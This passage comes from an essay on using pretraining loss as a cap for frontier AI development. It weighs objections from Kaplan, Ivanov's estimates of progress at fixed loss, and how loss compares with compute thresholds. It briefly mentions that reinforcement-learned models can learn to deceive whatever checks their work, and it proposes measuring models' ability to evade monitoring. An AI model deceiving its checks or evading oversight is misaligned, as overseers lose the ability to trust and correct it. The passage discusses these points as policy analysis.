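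Cyber also provides a direct counterexample. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses on OpenAI's graph. Yet GPT-5.5 could complete AISI's 32-step network attack, which no model had managed before April 2026. Loss therefore fails the equal-score test as a predictor of this dangerous capability. Any loss limit that allowed GPT-4.5 in early 2025 would probably have allowed GPT-5.5 as well.

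A defender of the proposal could accept Yudkowsky's point and argue that it supports limits. When nobody can predict what a much better base model will be able to do, it makes sense to stop at intervals and test before going further. Limits can serve this purpose as long as lower loss generally tends to bring new abilities. But they protect only against surprises from pretraining, and most of GPT-5.5's advantage over GPT-4.5 came after pretraining.

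### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve, but oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises three objections to using loss as a limit.

The first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1, for example, have the same loss but very different abilities. Pachocki acknowledges part of this when he notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. The other measurements he mentions could answer the objection if one of them covered the finished model, but in a period like 2024 and 2025 the proposal would then rely mainly on that measurement rather than on pretraining loss.

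Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change the measured loss through the way it organises training or formats the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but there is no limit to how capable it can be. More subtly, a company could scale every prediction down by 6% and spread the difference over all the other tokens, then reverse the change before using the model. This would add 0.06 to the loss, so a model at 0.76 would appear to be at 0.82, hiding almost three years of progress at OpenAI's old rate.

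Independent evaluators could catch such tricks by testing the model the company uses. Changes in training would be harder to police. A company might leave most code out of pretraining, pass the loss test, and add the code in a later stage. The rule would have to define where pretraining ends, and developers would have a strong incentive to arrange their training to satisfy the definition.

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. A model trained that way can learn unintended methods, including ways of deceiving whatever checks its work. The added danger depends on how many resources a cap would divert. Laboratories were already expanding reinforcement learning quickly without a cap, so some of the danger would exist anyway.

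### How much a cap could slow progress

Ivanov, working at the research group Aether, estimated how fast models improve when loss stays the same. The data cover 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model and fitted a linear equation:

ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

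The coefficient c, the yearly gain at fixed loss, was 6.9 ECI points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), and the equation fitted the scores well (R² = 0.90). Over the reasoning era, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast as overall progress (95% interval 35% to 75%).

If the same ratio held under a cap, progress would continue at about half speed. Each year of the cap would delay capabilities by almost six months, or between three and eight months across Ivanov's interval. Ivanov points out that this could still be worthwhile, and that half speed might be the right amount of slowdown. But if a laboratory stopped at the limit and spent two years improving its monitoring, its models would still be about 14 points more capable by the end.

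Ivanov cautions that the result may not transfer to closed models, and OpenAI's history supports this caution. If OpenAI had adopted a cap of 0.90 in May 2024, the cap would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, and OpenAI's best ECI score would probably still have risen by about 19 points in eleven months. Nearly all progress during that period was progress at fixed loss. In 2026, when OpenAI's base models were improving quickly, a cap would have restricted much more of its work.

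A cap would also lead developers to move staff and chips from pretraining to later training and longer thinking, which could push progress above 52%. But they might run out of improvements without better base models to build on, as Pachocki's argument about harnessing implies. Open-weight developers may also have gained by learning from stronger closed models, while laboratories already at the frontier would have no stronger models to learn from. Ivanov's data come from a period without a cap, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

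The cap would probably slow some dangerous capabilities more than others. Ivanov measures the outcome by the general index. If skill at exploiting software flaws gains 1.6 times as much as the index from everything other than lower loss, as in the earlier example of reasoning training, it would rise by 11 points a year under the cap and by about 17 without one. The cap would slow it by only 37%, and it would still advance almost as fast as general ability does today.

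A cap on pretraining loss should limit biological knowledge more than mathematical skill. Zhang and colleagues found that later training added a lot of mathematical skill but little knowledge, so a model would have fewer ways to learn more virology without better pretraining. Web access would weaken the cap's effect.

### Loss compared with raw compute

A clear advantage of limiting loss is that, unlike a FLOP threshold, the limit does not become more lenient as training methods improve. Magic reported matching another developer's base model with a fiftieth of the compute. A loss rule would treat those two models as equals, even though a compute rule would treat them very differently. A METR employee writing as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, called perplexity directionally much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

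| | Raw training compute | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining methods | Not captured | Captured |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts its operations, but not how useful they are | Not captured |
| Longer thinking during use | Not captured | Not captured |
| Available before training | Yes, from the plan | Only as a forecast |
| What an outsider needs to check it | Records of chips and training runs | The base model and unseen test text |
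| Comparison between laboratories | Needs common counting rules | Needs a common test and units |

Losses are hard to compare between laboratories because models divide text into tokens differently. Two models might predict a 120-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 24, but if one divides it into 30 tokens and the other into 24, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. A rule prohibiting losses below 0.90 per token would stop the first model and allow the second. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, considers such differences a serious practical obstacle. But if evaluators divide the total loss by the number of characters instead, both models score 0.20. Ivanov corrected for tokenization, so this part of the problem is solvable.

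OpenAI's own curve may have the same flaw. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve doesn't correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer uses longer tokens, loss per token would rise even if the model were no worse, which could hide some of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The long plateau would then be partly a measurement error, but this wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

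Toby Ord raised a different doubt, that the shape of OpenAI's graph might come from measuring loss on code. Developers have emphasized code more in recent models, so loss on code could fall much faster than loss on other text. OpenAI also admits that its held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks it's unlikely but possible that the shape is an artefact. Ivanov's results are mildly reassuring, because web text, code and miscellaneous writing gave strongly correlated losses and nearly the same final estimate. But the results come from open-weight models, so they can't show what OpenAI did with its own training data.

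A shared test would need text that no laboratory had trained on. Anthropic and OpenAI currently measure loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, and a limit of, say, 0.70 would mean something different for each company. OpenAI would have to give its code to competitors before they could measure their models on it. An independent body could instead keep a secret collection of recent text and test each base model on it, but it would need access to models before any later training, which counting FLOP does not require.

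Kaplan prefers to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also offers to share data with OpenAI and to support outside evaluators who would audit developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three related figures: the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute.

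These measures are closer to Kaplan's stated worry, AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. A model's ability to evade monitoring, in particular, is directly relevant to whether a laboratory should cross a limit, whereas a loss of 0.75 is no evidence either way. But a laboratory can test for that ability only after it has trained the model, while it can forecast loss before starting a large training run. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is no solid science of alignment yet. His measures also do not cover biological or cyber danger separately, so a cap that combined them with loss would still need direct tests for each of those dangers.
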